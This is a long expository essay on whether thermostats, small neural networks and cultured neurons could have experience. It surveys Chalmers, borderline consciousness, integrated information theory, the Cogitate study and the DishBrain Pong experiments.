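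Wilson answers that if her behaviour were only as flexible as the average thermostat's, it would be reasonable to conclude that she was unconscious. She argues that thermostats are too different from the known cases of experience, and that denying them experience is as reasonable as denying it to corpses. She calls this answer sensible but incomplete. It gives a reason to start with low odds that a thermostat has experience, but it can't be a general rule about behaviour, because people with locked-in syndrome, whom she mentions herself, are conscious and almost unable to move. We make an exception for them because of what we know about their brains. Her comparison tells us less about a culture of neurons that isn't connected to any equipment, because although the culture does even less than a thermostat, it is made of some of the same material as those brains.

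### Whether experience can be borderline

The point about *n* and *n* + 1 assumes that a system either definitely has experience or definitely lacks it. Baldness is different. Some heads are neither definitely bald nor definitely not bald, so nobody looks for the one hair that makes the difference. Chalmers thinks it much less plausible that experience could be indefinite in this way. If it can, it might fade out gradually somewhere between a mouse and a thermostat, leaving the thermostat with none.

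In a 2009 blog post, *One reason I'm worried about my concept*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel wrote that in theory there must be vague cases of experience, but that he couldn't imagine them or make sense of them. He later decided that being unable to imagine them doesn't matter. His *Borderline consciousness* (2023) lists four possibilities: nothing has experience, everything has it, there is a sharp line between things that have it and things that don't, or there are borderline cases. He regards the first two as highly counterintuitive and spends most of his effort on the third.

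When water freezes, many of its properties change at once. If experience also began with a large and sudden change, we might expect many other changes to accompany it. Schwitzgebel finds no evidence that this always happens when people fall asleep or wake from anaesthesia, or at any one moment in fetal development. A defender of the sharp line could say that experience switches on suddenly while little else changes, but then experience would seem to have hardly any effect on anything.

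Experience might instead begin with the smallest possible amount, which he calls a "luminous penny". It is then hard to say which animal has only that much. A lizard sees well, so if it has any experience, it presumably has more than a single grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and continues down to something like a thermostat. This is Chalmers's argument, and Schwitzgebel agrees that it is a problem for anyone who thinks experience begins sharply and with a tiny amount. He avoids the conclusion by rejecting the sharp beginning. Most scientific theories tie experience to something that comes in degrees, such as how widely a brain shares information or how flexibly an animal learns, so he expects experience to have borderline cases.

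The usual objection is that a borderline experience makes no sense. If there is anything it is like to be a snail, the snail has experience, and otherwise it has none. *Vagueness and Zombies* (Simon, 2016) compares experience to a light, which may be dim but is still on. *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (Michael Antony, 2008) sets conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that experience fails some of them. We can understand borderline baldness by picturing a row of heads with fewer and fewer hairs. On Schwitzgebel's account of the argument, experience has nothing that corresponds to the hairs. Having a point of view can't fill that role, since anything with a point of view already has experience. Physical features can't either, because our ordinary concept of experience doesn't specify which of them matter.

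Simon reaches a similar conclusion using the idea of zombies, which in philosophy are physical duplicates of people that have no experience. He thinks that any real borderline case of a word must have some description that would show a competent speaker that it is borderline. But if we can conceive of zombies, we can conceive of a creature that fits any given physical description and has no experience at all, so a physical description can't show that a creature is a borderline case.

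Schwitzgebel answers that it is incoherent to demand to know what a borderline state is like before believing in it, because there is nothing definite that a borderline state is like. He compares the demand to a pupil rejecting imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3*i* sheep. He also points out that people in 1500 used the concepts of gold and life well enough, even though they may have been wrong about which had sharp boundaries.

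This reply is convincing up to a point. Antony and Simon show that our concept of experience allows no borderline cases, but nature may not match the concept. Antony himself argues in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) that if our concept is both sharp and correct, then the common theories that tie experience to complex physical or functional properties are false. But Schwitzgebel's positive case assumes that experience depends on ordinary natural properties the way baldness depends on hair. Someone who thinks, as Chalmers does, that special laws connect experience to those properties could believe in a law with an exact threshold.

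Suppose a laboratory could build a piece of human cortex one cell at a time, and the finished cortex had experience. If experience is always definitely present or absent, then either a single neuron already had it or adding one particular cell or connection produced it. Someone who finds the second option absurd will be drawn towards attributing experience to single neurons, and perhaps to thermometers too. But if borderline cases are possible, then in the series from thermometer to neuron culture to brain, the thermometer can definitely lack experience and the brain definitely have it, while the question has no yes-or-no answer for some systems in between.

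Knowing that the boundary is blurred doesn't tell us where it is, so a culture of ten thousand cells might fall within the blurred area or well to either side of it. Being unsure whether a culture has experience doesn't make it a borderline case, just as not knowing whether a coin under a cup shows heads doesn't make it halfway between heads and tails.

### Why a panpsychist can deny that a thermometer feels

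If there is experience wherever there is information, and information wherever one thing causes another, then experience extends beyond thermostats. Chalmers accepts that some experience would probably be connected with rocks and electrons too, and that this is a kind of panpsychism. Many other panpsychists don't think a thermometer feels anything.

The philosopher Galen Strawson is one example. According to Wilson, Strawson thinks experience can't arise from things without experience the way a flock arises from birds, so the smallest constituents of matter must have some faint experience of their own. But he denies that everyday inanimate objects have experience. If everyone in a crowd has a headache, there isn't a further headache that belongs to the crowd. Similarly, on this view, a thermometer is made of tiny things that may each have experience, but it has none of its own.

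Chalmers says that a rock may contain systems with experiences, but that those experiences would not belong to the rock, just as his own do not belong to his office. He is more willing to speak of a thermostat's experiences, because its information states mark it out as a single system.

A panpsychist could say that every collection of particles has its own experience. Schwitzgebel estimates that each particle in your body would then belong to something like $10^{10^{79}}$ conscious systems, one for each way of combining it with others in the observable universe. Most panpsychists will want a rule for which collections have experience. That rule will have either a sharp boundary or borderline cases, so they face the same choice as everyone else.

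Those who think a thermostat has experience also have to explain why a brain has a single experience and not just a collection of tiny ones. A brain consists of the same kinds of particles as a thermometer, and it isn't clear how billions of tiny experiences could add up to one person's view of a room. Philosophers call this the combination problem. Chalmers considers it the hardest problem for this kind of view, because a person's experience is smooth and unified, while a mere sum of tiny ones ought to be jagged. He suggests that they might combine according to the information the particles carry jointly, through their effects on one another, rather than according to their positions in space. If that fails, a separate law might produce a larger experience whenever the small ones carry the right sort of joint information. He has not worked out either idea and leaves the question open.

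Electrons in a culture are no different from electrons in a thermometer, so if a panpsychist thinks that only one of the two feels anything, the reason must lie in how the parts combine. The culture can be divided like a pile of sand, but that doesn't rule out its being a single subject. If you cut it in two and enough cells survive, you get two smaller cultures that can go on firing, whereas half a thermometer can't measure temperature. In that respect the culture is more of a heap than the thermometer. But surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain in some people with epilepsy, and even philosophers who think that this leaves two subjects don't conclude that the brain was a heap before the operation.

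How a system's parts affect one another seems a better guide to whether it has experience, and by that measure the dish of neurons is a stronger candidate than the thermometer. The neurons excite one another in many directions and produce bursts together, whereas the thermometer's signal runs one way, from the thermistor to the display. We don't know how much of this mutual influence a system would need to have experience.

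A culture could also contain experience without having any of its own. Chalmers says that if one of his neurons had an experience, that experience wouldn't be part of his own. By the same reasoning, a dish might hold ten thousand faint subjects and no larger one. The number of subjects may also be indefinite. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* describes a mind, modelled on one in a science fiction novel, that is neither definitely one subject nor definitely many.

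### What counts as the system

In *Notes on consciousness. (VIII) Is a thermostat conscious?*, the neuroscientist Romain Brette objects to the idea of a conscious thermostat because the theory behind it fails to define a conscious subject sensibly, not merely because the idea defies intuition. If any part of a conscious system can also be conscious, your brain produces an infinite number of minds. Brette directs this objection at integrated information theory, which he regards as a formal version of Chalmers's proposal, but it applies to Chalmers's version as well.

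A thermostat has three information states with respect to the heater. If it also has a display that shows tenths of a degree, it has hundreds with respect to the display. The law doesn't determine whether this thermostat has a very simple experience, a more detailed one, or both. A plain thermometer, which only displays its reading, would have a richer range of possible experiences than a thermostat without a display. For a culture playing Pong, the system could be the cells, the cells and the electrodes, or the whole loop including the computer that runs the game.

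Chalmers recognizes that counting the effects of his brain processes slightly differently gives slightly different sets of information states, so there might be several near-copies of him in his own head. He finds this harder to accept than experience in simple systems, and he looks for a restriction that would prevent it. One possibility is that information gives rise to experience only if it is amplified, so that small differences have large effects. That wouldn't exclude a thermostat, in which a change of one count can switch on several kilowatts of heating, and a light switch might meet the condition too. He admits that plenty of amplified information doesn't seem conscious. He also considers counting only "active" or "natural" kinds of causation, but doesn't say exactly what those would be.

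Brette also objects, much as Searle did, that information exists only for an observer. The rest of the thermostat would work the same way if a random number generator replaced the sensor, so he concludes that the thermostat can't be conscious of temperature. That conclusion is probably right, but it doesn't refute Chalmers's suggestion, because information in Chalmers's sense needn't be about anything and the flash needn't be a feeling of warmth. A reader commenting on the post makes a similar point, that a current injected into the visual cortex makes a person see a spot of light when there is none.

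Brette also argues that experience needs change, so a thermostat that stays in one state has none. The example is from the television series *Bewitched*, in which Samantha twitches her nose and everyone else freezes, experiencing nothing until she does it again. Chalmers wonders about this too and says he doesn't know the answer. The argument works best against an old-fashioned thermostat with a metal strip, since the chip in a digital one keeps taking readings even when the room stays at the same temperature, and neurons in a culture keep firing.

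Brette thinks that a brain may build models of its own signals by finding out how they respond to its actions, much as a scientist does with experiments. He imagines being a tiny person inside a thermostat who sees only a two-valued signal and can choose when to heat. With some memory, this person would find that heating flips the signal after a delay, and that when the heating stops, the signal flips back after a time that depends on how long the heating lasted. To this person, "temperature" would, in a way, mean that pattern. An ordinary thermostat can't discover the pattern, because its signal determines when it heats and it keeps no record of the timing. A brain may be able to discover such patterns, but Brette doesn't show that experience requires this ability. Cultured neurons, whose connections change with use, might be able to learn such a pattern if their firing controlled the heater.

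## What theories of consciousness imply about very small networks

Chalmers challenged his readers to name something that experience requires and a thermostat lacks. Several neuroscientific theories of consciousness seem to supply a candidate. Each identifies a process that occurs in the brain when a person is aware of a sight or sound and doesn't occur when they aren't, so in principle we could look for the same process in a thermometer or a dish of neurons. But once someone describes the process precisely, a handful of cells can usually carry it out.

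### Networks of two to nine neurons

Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory is mainly about vision. Signals from the eye first pass forward through one area of cortex after another, and this can pick out shapes, colours and even faces without the person being aware of them. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones. Connections like these, through which a unit's activity later affects that same unit, are called recurrent, and Lamme thinks we become aware of what we see only when signals travel along them.

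Mudrik, Boly and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, collected statements of five theories from their own supporters. The evidence listed for Lamme's theory includes masking, in which a second image follows a briefly flashed one so closely that the viewer never sees the first. Masking and anaesthesia both disrupt the recurrent signals but leave the forward sweep intact. *Is recurrent processing necessary and/or sufficient for consciousness?* (2010) questions whether recurrence is what makes processing conscious. It argues that people may take in the gist of a scene through the forward sweep alone, and that recurrent processing also occurs in visual cortex for objects the viewer can't see.

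Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) raise a different objection in *Consciousness & the small network argument*. Two neurons connected to each other already form a recurrent system. If recurrence is sufficient for consciousness, those two neurons are conscious. Hardly anyone believes that, so recurrence can't be sufficient.

A digital thermometer may also contain such pairs. A common type of one-bit memory cell consists of two inverters, circuits that turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. Each inverter's output is the other's input, and this loop holds the bit. A clinical thermometer that stores its highest ten-bit count in these cells has at least ten tiny recurrent networks.

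Herzog and colleagues examine other proposed conditions in the same way. Some theories tie consciousness to neurons firing in synchrony, which three interconnected neurons can do. A culture of cortical cells far exceeds this requirement whenever it fires in a burst.

Stephen Grossberg's theory concerns resonance, in which the winner of a competition between neurons and the neurons that feed it keep one another active. Seven neurons are enough for this: three that compete, three that provide input and one that controls how exact a match must be. The objection only partly applies to Grossberg's theory because, as Herzog and colleagues themselves note, he says all conscious states are resonant but doesn't assert that all resonant states are conscious.

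A thermostat can illustrate theories that tie consciousness to a loop of perception and action. One neuron represents the temperature sensor and another represents the heater's switch. The sensor neuron connects to the switch neuron, but there is no connection back, so the loop closes only through the air in the room. A theory that requires recurrence inside the system would therefore exclude this thermostat, while a theory that requires only a loop through the world would include it.

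The last case is a measure of complexity that Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman proposed in 1998. It favours a group of neurons that interact strongly with one another, only weakly with the rest of the network, and have many possible states. Herzog and colleagues build a network of nine neurons in three groups of three, with very weak connections between groups. Each neuron's state consists of *p* bits. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, and so on, halving the time at each step. All *p* votes then take

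$$200\,(1 - 2^{-p}) \text{ milliseconds}$$

which is always less than 200, so a group can agree on as many bits as we like within a fifth of a second. Real neurons couldn't keep this up. The eighth vote would last about 0.8 milliseconds, less than the duration of a typical spike, so a group of living cells would have to stop at around seven bits. That still gives 128 joint states, which is a lot for three cells, and electronic units could go further.

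The number of cells in a culture is not by itself a reason to think that the culture has experience. Herzog and colleagues imagine ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its two neighbours, and see no reason why this row should be any more capable of consciousness than a row of three. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, offers some support for this view, because it contains most of the brain's neurons, yet people with severe damage to it remain conscious. Nine neurons might still be too few, since a large number could be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient.

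Adding attention or cognition to the criteria doesn't obviously help either. In a model, attention can be one extra input from a second small group of neurons. A pocket calculator performs a cognitive task, finding the square root of 2, better than most people do, but it is presumably not conscious. Herzog and colleagues conclude that recurrence, complexity and the other proposed criteria may well be necessary for consciousness, but that they need an additional condition that nobody has specified.

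### Workspaces, higher-order states and predictions

The small network argument became one of four tests that *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness* (Doerig, Schurger and Herzog, 2020) applies to thirteen theories. A theory should explain the difference between conscious and unconscious cases, as in masking or sleep. It should also withstand an objection about "unfolding" networks (described below), address the small network argument, and provide a way to determine which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

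Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed into a neuronal theory, passes most of these tests. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) start from the observation that most processing in brains and machines is not conscious. For example, we keep our balance and parse sentences without awareness of how we do it. But at any moment, a small part of the brain's information is available throughout the brain, so we can talk about it, hold it in mind and combine it with other thoughts. According to the theory, coalitions of neurons compete, and the winner sets off a sudden, self-sustaining burst of activity called ignition, which broadcasts its content across the brain. The theory holds that being conscious of something is having it broadcast in this way.

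A system can broadcast information with only a few parts. Doerig and colleagues describe two outlying neurons connected to a small recurrent workspace, and think this network meets the conditions of global workspace theory. The data bus in many ordinary chips is comparable. It is a shared set of wires on which one component at a time places a number for the others to read. The immune system also broadcasts signals through the body. If all these systems have a workspace, the theory implies that consciousness is far more widespread than its supporters want to accept.

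According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the system also represents itself as being in that state. Someone can process the colour red without awareness, and becomes aware of it when they also represent themselves as seeing red. If any second stage of processing that represents the first is enough, then a simple two-stage program would qualify, and a thermostat that detects its own broken wire would come close.

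Predictive processing theories describe the brain as constantly predicting its input and correcting itself when the prediction is wrong. A few lines of code could make a thermometer do this. If it predicts a count of 380 and gets 383, the error is 3, and it might raise its next prediction by half of that. Karl Friston and Anil Seth, who have connected predictive processing with consciousness, have much richer models in mind, but anyone applying those models to a thermometer would have to say which of the additional features matter for consciousness.

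Doerig and colleagues pose a dilemma for several of these theories. If "thought" or "prediction" has a precise computational meaning, tiny networks can do it, but if it means whatever human brains do, we can't apply the theory to anything else. Anyone applying the theories to cultured neurons faces the same choice. A loose definition of broadcasting probably includes a culture, since a burst of activity spreads from a few cells to thousands, while one that refers to the human prefrontal cortex excludes it for no clear reason.

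### How supporters of the theories reply

One reply is that these theories were never meant to apply to a few neurons on their own. The blog post *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020) suggests that workspace, higher-order and predictive theories supplement existing neuroscientific knowledge about brains. Pressing the accelerator explains why a running car speeds up, but it has no such effect if the pedal is detached from the car. Similarly, recurrence or broadcasting might explain why a working brain becomes aware of one image and not another, but produce no awareness in a network that lacks everything else a brain has.

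That seems a fair defence of what the theories say about brains, but it also means we can't use them to tell whether a culture has experience. A flat layer of cortical cells is separated from the system in which it normally works, and we'd need to know how much of the rest of the brain is required for experience.

Other supporters say that the theories always required more than the tiny networks provide. Naccache (2020), who helped to develop the workspace theory, thinks it can solve the small network problem. In the paper by Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene describes a workspace much larger than four neurons, made up of widely distributed neurons with long fibres that let otherwise separate specialised systems share information flexibly. A culture has no obvious specialised systems that need to share information, so it fails this condition even though it has thousands of times more cells than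 the toy network.

Michel and Lau give the most detailed reply of this kind in *Higher-order theories do just fine*. In Lau's version of higher-order theory, a conscious system has to distinguish sensory activity caused by the outside world from activity it generated itself, as in imagination. It also has to distinguish meaningful signals from noise, and pass the results to a general system for forming beliefs and making rational decisions. The thermostat with the broken wire does a little to separate signals from noise, but it does neither of the other tasks. A culture of neurons, as far as anyone knows, has no general reasoning system that could receive the results.

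Michel and Lau therefore avoid the small network argument, but their theory now excludes the thermostat mainly by requiring a general capacity for reasoning, which is a demanding condition. The hard-criteria paper anticipates this move and asks whether the added ingredients explain more about consciousness than the mechanism the theory started with. Michel and Lau could plausibly answer that the ingredients work only in combination. That answer leaves open whether simple animals that feel pain but hardly reason would qualify as conscious.

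One can also accept that tiny networks have a tiny amount of consciousness, as Herzog and colleagues say Lamme does. This view faces the combination problem. Herzog and colleagues ask whether connecting two conscious three-neuron networks would result in one subject, two, or several overlapping ones. Doerig and colleagues raise the same problem for the billions of small networks in a brain and call it the large network argument.

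Whether it is absurd to accept that small networks have tiny amounts of consciousness depends on how good our reasons are for thinking they have none. Herzog and colleagues assume that two connected neurons have no experience, which is the kind of assumption Chalmers asked people to justify. They have shown that several theories conflict with what nearly everyone believes about small networks. This counts against the theories, but it would count more if there were better evidence for the belief.

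### Integrated information theory

Tononi's later work, integrated information theory, implies that very small systems can be conscious and includes a proposed measure of how much consciousness they have. It starts from features that its supporters think every experience has, such as being unified and being one specific way, rather than from the brain. According to the theory, a physical system has corresponding features only if its parts affect one another as a whole, in a way that no division of the system into separate parts can capture. Integrated information, written Φ (phi), measures the degree to which they do.

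Tononi's group has published several versions of Φ, and the 2008 version is simple enough to work out by hand for two units. In one such network, units A and B are each either 0 or 1, and at every tick each takes the other's previous value. If A is now 1 and B is now 0, we can be certain that A was 0 and B was 1 one tick earlier, whereas without knowing the current state we would have to treat all four possible earlier states of the pair as equally likely.

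Now divide the pair and consider each unit by itself, with random noise in place of the signal from the other. A's present value came from B, so on its own it gives no information about A's earlier value. The same goes for B. Taken separately, the two units leave all four earlier states equally likely. Φ compares the two sets of probabilities:

$$\Phi = \sum_s p(s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of an earlier state *s* given the present state of the whole pair, and *q*(*s*) is its probability given the parts taken separately. For the state that occurred, *p* is 1 and *q* is 1/4, and for the other three states *p* is 0. So Φ is log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

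In a one-way chain, B copies A, but A takes its value from outside the pair. If B is now 0, A must have been 0, while B's earlier value remains unknown. The whole pair therefore leaves two possible earlier states, each with a probability of 1/2, and the separate units again leave four. The formula gives log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Doerig and colleagues repeat the familiar statement that one-way networks have a Φ of zero, but that statement belongs to later versions of the theory, which also consider cutting connections in one direction only. Nothing in the chain runs from B to A, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and Φ is zero.

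For larger systems, the 2008 calculation compares the possible divisions and uses the one that loses the least information, after correcting for the sizes of the parts. To compute Φ, version 4.0, from 2023, considers what a system's present state implies about both its previous and next states, and it uses a different formula to compare probabilities. The score of 2 bits therefore doesn't carry over to version 4.0, but the parts must still affect one another in both directions.

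A photodiode, one of the simplest sensors, turns light into an electrical signal. Suppose it passes that signal to a detector and receives nothing back. Tononi accepted in 2008 that such a device has exactly one bit of consciousness. Under later versions of his integrated information theory, it has none unless the detector also affects the photodiode.

A camera sensor with a million photodiodes can distinguish an enormous number of images. But each photodiode works independently, so dividing the sensor into two halves loses no information. The Φ of the whole sensor is therefore zero on either version, which is how the theory explains why a camera doesn't see, even though it records far more detail than some animals do. Each photodiode might have one bit of Φ on the 2008 measure, but nothing would experience the whole picture.

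Because the digital thermometer's signal runs only one way, the device as a whole has zero Φ under the later versions of integrated information theory. But its chip contains many small loops. If we treat the two inverters in a memory cell as units that change in step, the 2008 formula gives them 2 bits, the same as for two units that copy each other. In 2024, Findlay and colleagues applied the theory's later principles to a small computer made of logic gates. They found that it split into many small systems with low Φ, even when it simulated a system that formed a single whole. A thermometer's chip would presumably split up too. So the theory implies that the thermometer feels no warmth, but probably also that its chip contains tiny experiences that have nothing to do with temperature.

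The cells in a neuron culture excite one another, so some group of them almost certainly has a Φ above zero, but nobody can calculate its value. There are 511 ways to divide ten units into two groups, but about 10^3,010 ways to divide ten thousand, and the calculation must also account for each cell's possible states and its effects on the others.

More firing does not mean more consciousness in integrated information theory. Its supporters aim to explain why experience disappears in certain epileptic seizures, when neurons fire as much as they can and almost in unison, and in deep sleep, when many continue to fire. Mature neuron cultures also alternate between bursts and quiet, so their Φ could be lower than their dense wiring suggests. Under the theory, what neurons are ready to do also matters, so a culture could in principle have experience while all its cells were silent, and experiments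 that record only spikes would miss much of what matters.

Under the theory's rule for overlapping systems, only the one with the highest Φ has experience. Doerig and colleagues worry that this could leave the whole universe as the only conscious thing, because they say that a system always has at least as much Φ as any of its parts. The camera is a counterexample, since its Φ is zero on the 2008 measure while each photodiode has 1 bit. Their other objection, that several formulas fit the theory's starting points and can rank systems differently, seems sounder.

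### Aaronson's grids

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in 2014 that integrated information theory attributes too much consciousness to some simple systems. One of his examples is a large square grid of XOR gates, each connected to its neighbours. An XOR gate is a logic gate that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The grid does nothing that would ordinarily be called thinking.

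The grid scores high because any cut that divides an *n*-by-*n* grid into two equal halves crosses roughly *n* connections or more. The information lost in a division therefore grows without limit as the grid grows, so some grid would have a higher Φ than a human brain, whatever the brain's Φ may be. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) says Tononi agreed that systems of this kind can have arbitrarily high Φ. Some large random networks can as well.

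Tononi therefore accepted that a suitable grid would be conscious. He replied that we shouldn't reject a theory because it contradicts our intuitions about unfamiliar systems, and he asked his critic to imagine looking at a blank wall. Nothing happens and we have nothing to work out, yet we experience a large expanse in which every location is related to every other. Tononi thinks this experience of space comes from grid-like connections in the back of the human cortex. If so, the idea of a conscious grid is less ridiculous than it first appears.

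Aaronson thought that a theory of consciousness has to agree with us about the clearest cases, or we have no reason to think it is about consciousness. He and Tononi disagree about whether the grid is a clear case. We know that people are conscious when awake and usually not under deep anaesthesia, so these cases can count against a theory. We have no known cases of conscious or unconscious grids to test a theory against, and Doerig and colleagues make the same point about tiny networks. This weakens Aaronson's objection, but it also means that Tononi can't support his view with evidence about grids.

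Aaronson's example shows how little Φ depends on what a system is for. Connecting every detector in the camera to its neighbours through suitable gates could raise its Φ from zero to a very large number without improving its pictures. The theory also gives no support for distinguishing a thermometer from a culture on the grounds that one is electronic and the other is alive, since a large chip with the right layout would have a higher Φ than the dish.

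### Unfolding a network

The unfolding argument concerns whether any experiment could support a theory that makes recurrence essential to consciousness. Doerig and colleagues start from the mathematical result that a one-way network can approximate any recurrent network's input-output function as closely as we like. For example, we can copy the whole recurrent network once for each moment and have each copy send signals only to the next, so that no signal returns to the unit it came from. Unfolding one second of activity in a culture of 10,000 neurons, treated as changing once every millisecond, would take ten million units.

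Doerig and colleagues conclude that theories on which consciousness requires recurrent processing are either false or unscientific. If a surgeon replaced the recurrent part of someone's brain that processes sound with a one-way implant that produced the same output for every input, the rest of the brain would get exactly the same signals as before. The patient would still say that they enjoy the sound of rain, and would perform identically in every hearing test. If the patient still hears, recurrence isn't necessary for conscious experience. If they have lost all experience of sound, as these theories imply, no report or behaviour could ever confirm it.

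They also argue that the content of a system's experience can differ from what it reports. One could insert a recurrent circuit into a one-way network and add one-way circuits that cancel its effect on the output. Integrated information theory could imply that this system experiences smelling ham while it reports seeing a cat.

The argument's mathematics guarantees that a one-way network can match a recurrent one only for a limited time, as the thermostat shows. Near its target temperature, a thermostat has to store whether the heater is on, and a one-way version can only determine this from a record of recent readings. If the record covers an hour and the temperature has stayed between 19 and 21 °C for longer than that, the one-way thermostat can no longer determine whether the heater should be on, whereas the recurrent one stores this for as long as it has power. Doerig and colleagues can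 reply that every experiment ends, so a long enough record would always be sufficient. They accept that brains probably became recurrent because a one-way brain with the same abilities would usually need far more neurons.

Defenders of recurrence also reject the assumption that science should treat systems with the same inputs and outputs as equivalent. *Criteria for empirical theories of consciousness should focus on the explanatory power* (2021) argues that a test based on this assumption isn't neutral between theories, because it favours those that define consciousness by what a system does. A theory about mechanisms can instead use evidence from inside the brain. Researchers start with what people report, but once they find that awareness occurs with a certain mechanism, they might reasonably rely on that mechanism when reports are missing.

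This reply seems right that the evidence needn't be worthless just because someone could build a device that behaves the same way. But every participant in the experiments has a recurrent brain that also performs the usual functions. Since recurrence and these functions have always occurred together, it is hard to determine from the experiments which is responsible for experience. That matters for the neuron culture, which has plenty of recurrence but few of the functions.

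Michel and Lau extend the worry to theories that favour particular biological parts, such as NMDA receptors or loops between the cortex and the thalamus (a relay deep in the brain). They ask whether those parts would remain conscious if isolated from the rest of the brain's functions. Neurons in a dish are in a similar situation, because they have kept some of their biology but lost almost all the functions it used to serve.

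### The Cogitate test

In 2025, a large collaboration called Cogitate published a test of the workspace and integrated information theories in *Nature*. Supporters of both theories had agreed in advance on what each predicted. Such agreement is useful because, as Mudrik and colleagues report, an earlier analysis could predict which theory an experiment would support from its choice of methods alone.

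The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the researchers recorded their brain activity. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible. Workspace theory predicted ignition involving the front of the brain when the picture appeared and again when it disappeared, as the content of experience changed.

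Neither theory's predictions were all confirmed. Areas at the back of the brain held information about the picture for as long as it lasted, but the researchers didn't find the predicted sustained synchrony there. The front of the brain carried information about what kind of thing a person was looking at, but little about some other features, such as which way a face was turned, and the second ignition was mostly missing. Rony Hirschhorn, a member of the team, said in a 2025 interview with Paul Middlebrooks that "both theories have some homework to do". Supporters of the workspace theory stress its successes. *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’* points to brief ignition after the picture appeared, in the predicted period of 200 to 800 milliseconds and regardless of how long the picture stayed.

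These results bear on where and when activity related to awareness occurs in an adult human brain. The supporters had to add assumptions about human anatomy to their general principles to make such predictions. The missing synchrony is a problem for integrated information theory's account of the back of the cortex, but the researchers didn't calculate the Φ of anyone's brain. Supporters of the theory could revise that account and still hold that two connected units are conscious. The experiment also didn't test how small a workspace could be. All the participants had billions of neurons and could say what they saw, so the results neither support nor exclude experience in a pair of inverters or a layer of ten thousand cells.

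## What cultured neurons have been made to do

The people in the Cogitate experiment could say what they saw. Researchers can't get such reports from neurons in a dish, but they can let the neurons' firing control something and see whether the firing changes. In the best-known attempt, Kagan and colleagues used a system called DishBrain to have cultures play Pong. The cultures improved slightly, and the word "sentience" in the paper's title started an argument that continued after the news coverage ended.

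### How a dish plays Pong

In this version of Pong, a ball bounces around a rectangular court and the player slides a paddle along one wall to return it. Each dish held about 800,000 mouse cells or about a million human ones. The cells grew over some 26,000 electrodes covering eight square millimetres, and the equipment could read 1,024 of them at a time.

Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position. Which electrode pulsed depended on where the ball was relative to the paddle, and the pulses sped up from 4 a second when the ball was at the far wall to 40 a second when it reached the paddle's wall.

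To move the paddle, the software counted spikes in areas of the dish away from the stimulated one. Some areas counted as "up" and others as "down", and the paddle moved in the direction of the more active areas. In many dishes the cells on one side fired more and would have driven the paddle into a corner, so the software scaled the counts to compensate. It did not adapt to the cells in any other way. Every dish used the same layout, and the cells had grown without regard to it, so a culture could play better only if its firing changed.

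After a hit, all eight electrodes pulsed together 100 times a second for a tenth of a second. After a miss, randomly chosen electrodes pulsed at random times for four seconds, at twice the voltage. The stimulation then stopped for four seconds before a new ball set off in a random direction.

### Why noise might teach a culture anything

A rat will learn a game for food. A layer of cortical cells can't eat and has no reward system, so Kagan and colleagues needed some other consequence, and they took one from the free energy principle. In this theory, the "surprise" that a system tends to avoid is a measure of how improbable its input is. If an input has probability *p*, its surprise is

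$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

A pulse that always arrives at all eight electrodes has a probability of 1 and a surprise of zero. A pulse equally likely to arrive at any one of the eight has a surprise of 3 bits. Free energy can never be smaller than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also keeps its surprise low.

A system can reduce surprise by improving its predictions or by acting to make its input more predictable. Better predictions don't help against random noise, but in DishBrain the noise came only after a miss, so a culture could reduce it by returning the ball. If the theory is right, the cells should gradually shift towards firing patterns that return the ball, without reward or any knowledge of Pong.

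### How much the cells improved

Kagan and colleagues compared the average number of hits before a miss in the first five minutes of each twenty-minute session with the average in the remaining fifteen. Because every rally ends in one miss, this average also gives the approximate share of balls returned. An average of 1.13 hits, for example, means the neurons returned 1.13 of every 2.13 balls, or 53%.

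| What moved the paddle | Hits per rally, first 5 minutes | Hits per rally, minutes 6 to 20 | Balls returned, minutes 6 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cells | 0.67 | 1.13 | 53% |
| Mouse cells | 0.78 | 1.02 | 50% |
| Cells receiving no signals | 0.77 | 0.82 | 45% |
| Fluid without cells | 0.90 | 0.87 | 47% |
| Random noise in a computer | 0.83 | 0.80 | 44% |

Only the cultures that received signals improved significantly, although those that received none had the same scaling software. The computer noise moved the paddle further than any culture did but didn't produce better play, so moving the paddle more doesn't by itself explain the cells' improvement.

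The effect is small. By the end, human cells returned about six more balls in every hundred than a dish without cells. They had done worse than the empty dish in the first five minutes, so much of their improvement was recovery from a bad start. They still missed 48% of first balls, against 53% for the empty dish, and didn't have significantly more rallies of over three hits. Mouse cells did have more long rallies than the empty dish, but didn't miss significantly fewer first balls.

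The evidence is also a little weaker than the published significance levels suggest. The 239 sessions with signals came from only 20 cultures, and the main analysis treats the sessions as independent. Sessions with the same culture are probably more alike than sessions with different cultures.

Kagan and colleagues found that the cultures improved clearly within sessions but not robustly from one day to the next, and seemed to learn the game afresh each time. The researchers think this is to be expected because cortical cells don't specialise in long-term memory.

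### Whether the feedback did the teaching

A follow-up of 486 sessions varied the feedback, this time comparing each culture's play with its play at rest, when its firing moved the paddle but it received no signals. With the full feedback, rallies after the first five minutes were 43% longer than at rest. When silence replaced the noise after a miss, and nothing marked a hit, they were 21% longer. In the last condition, the ball bounced on after a miss and the cells still received its position, but their rallies were only 8% longer and they showed no learning.

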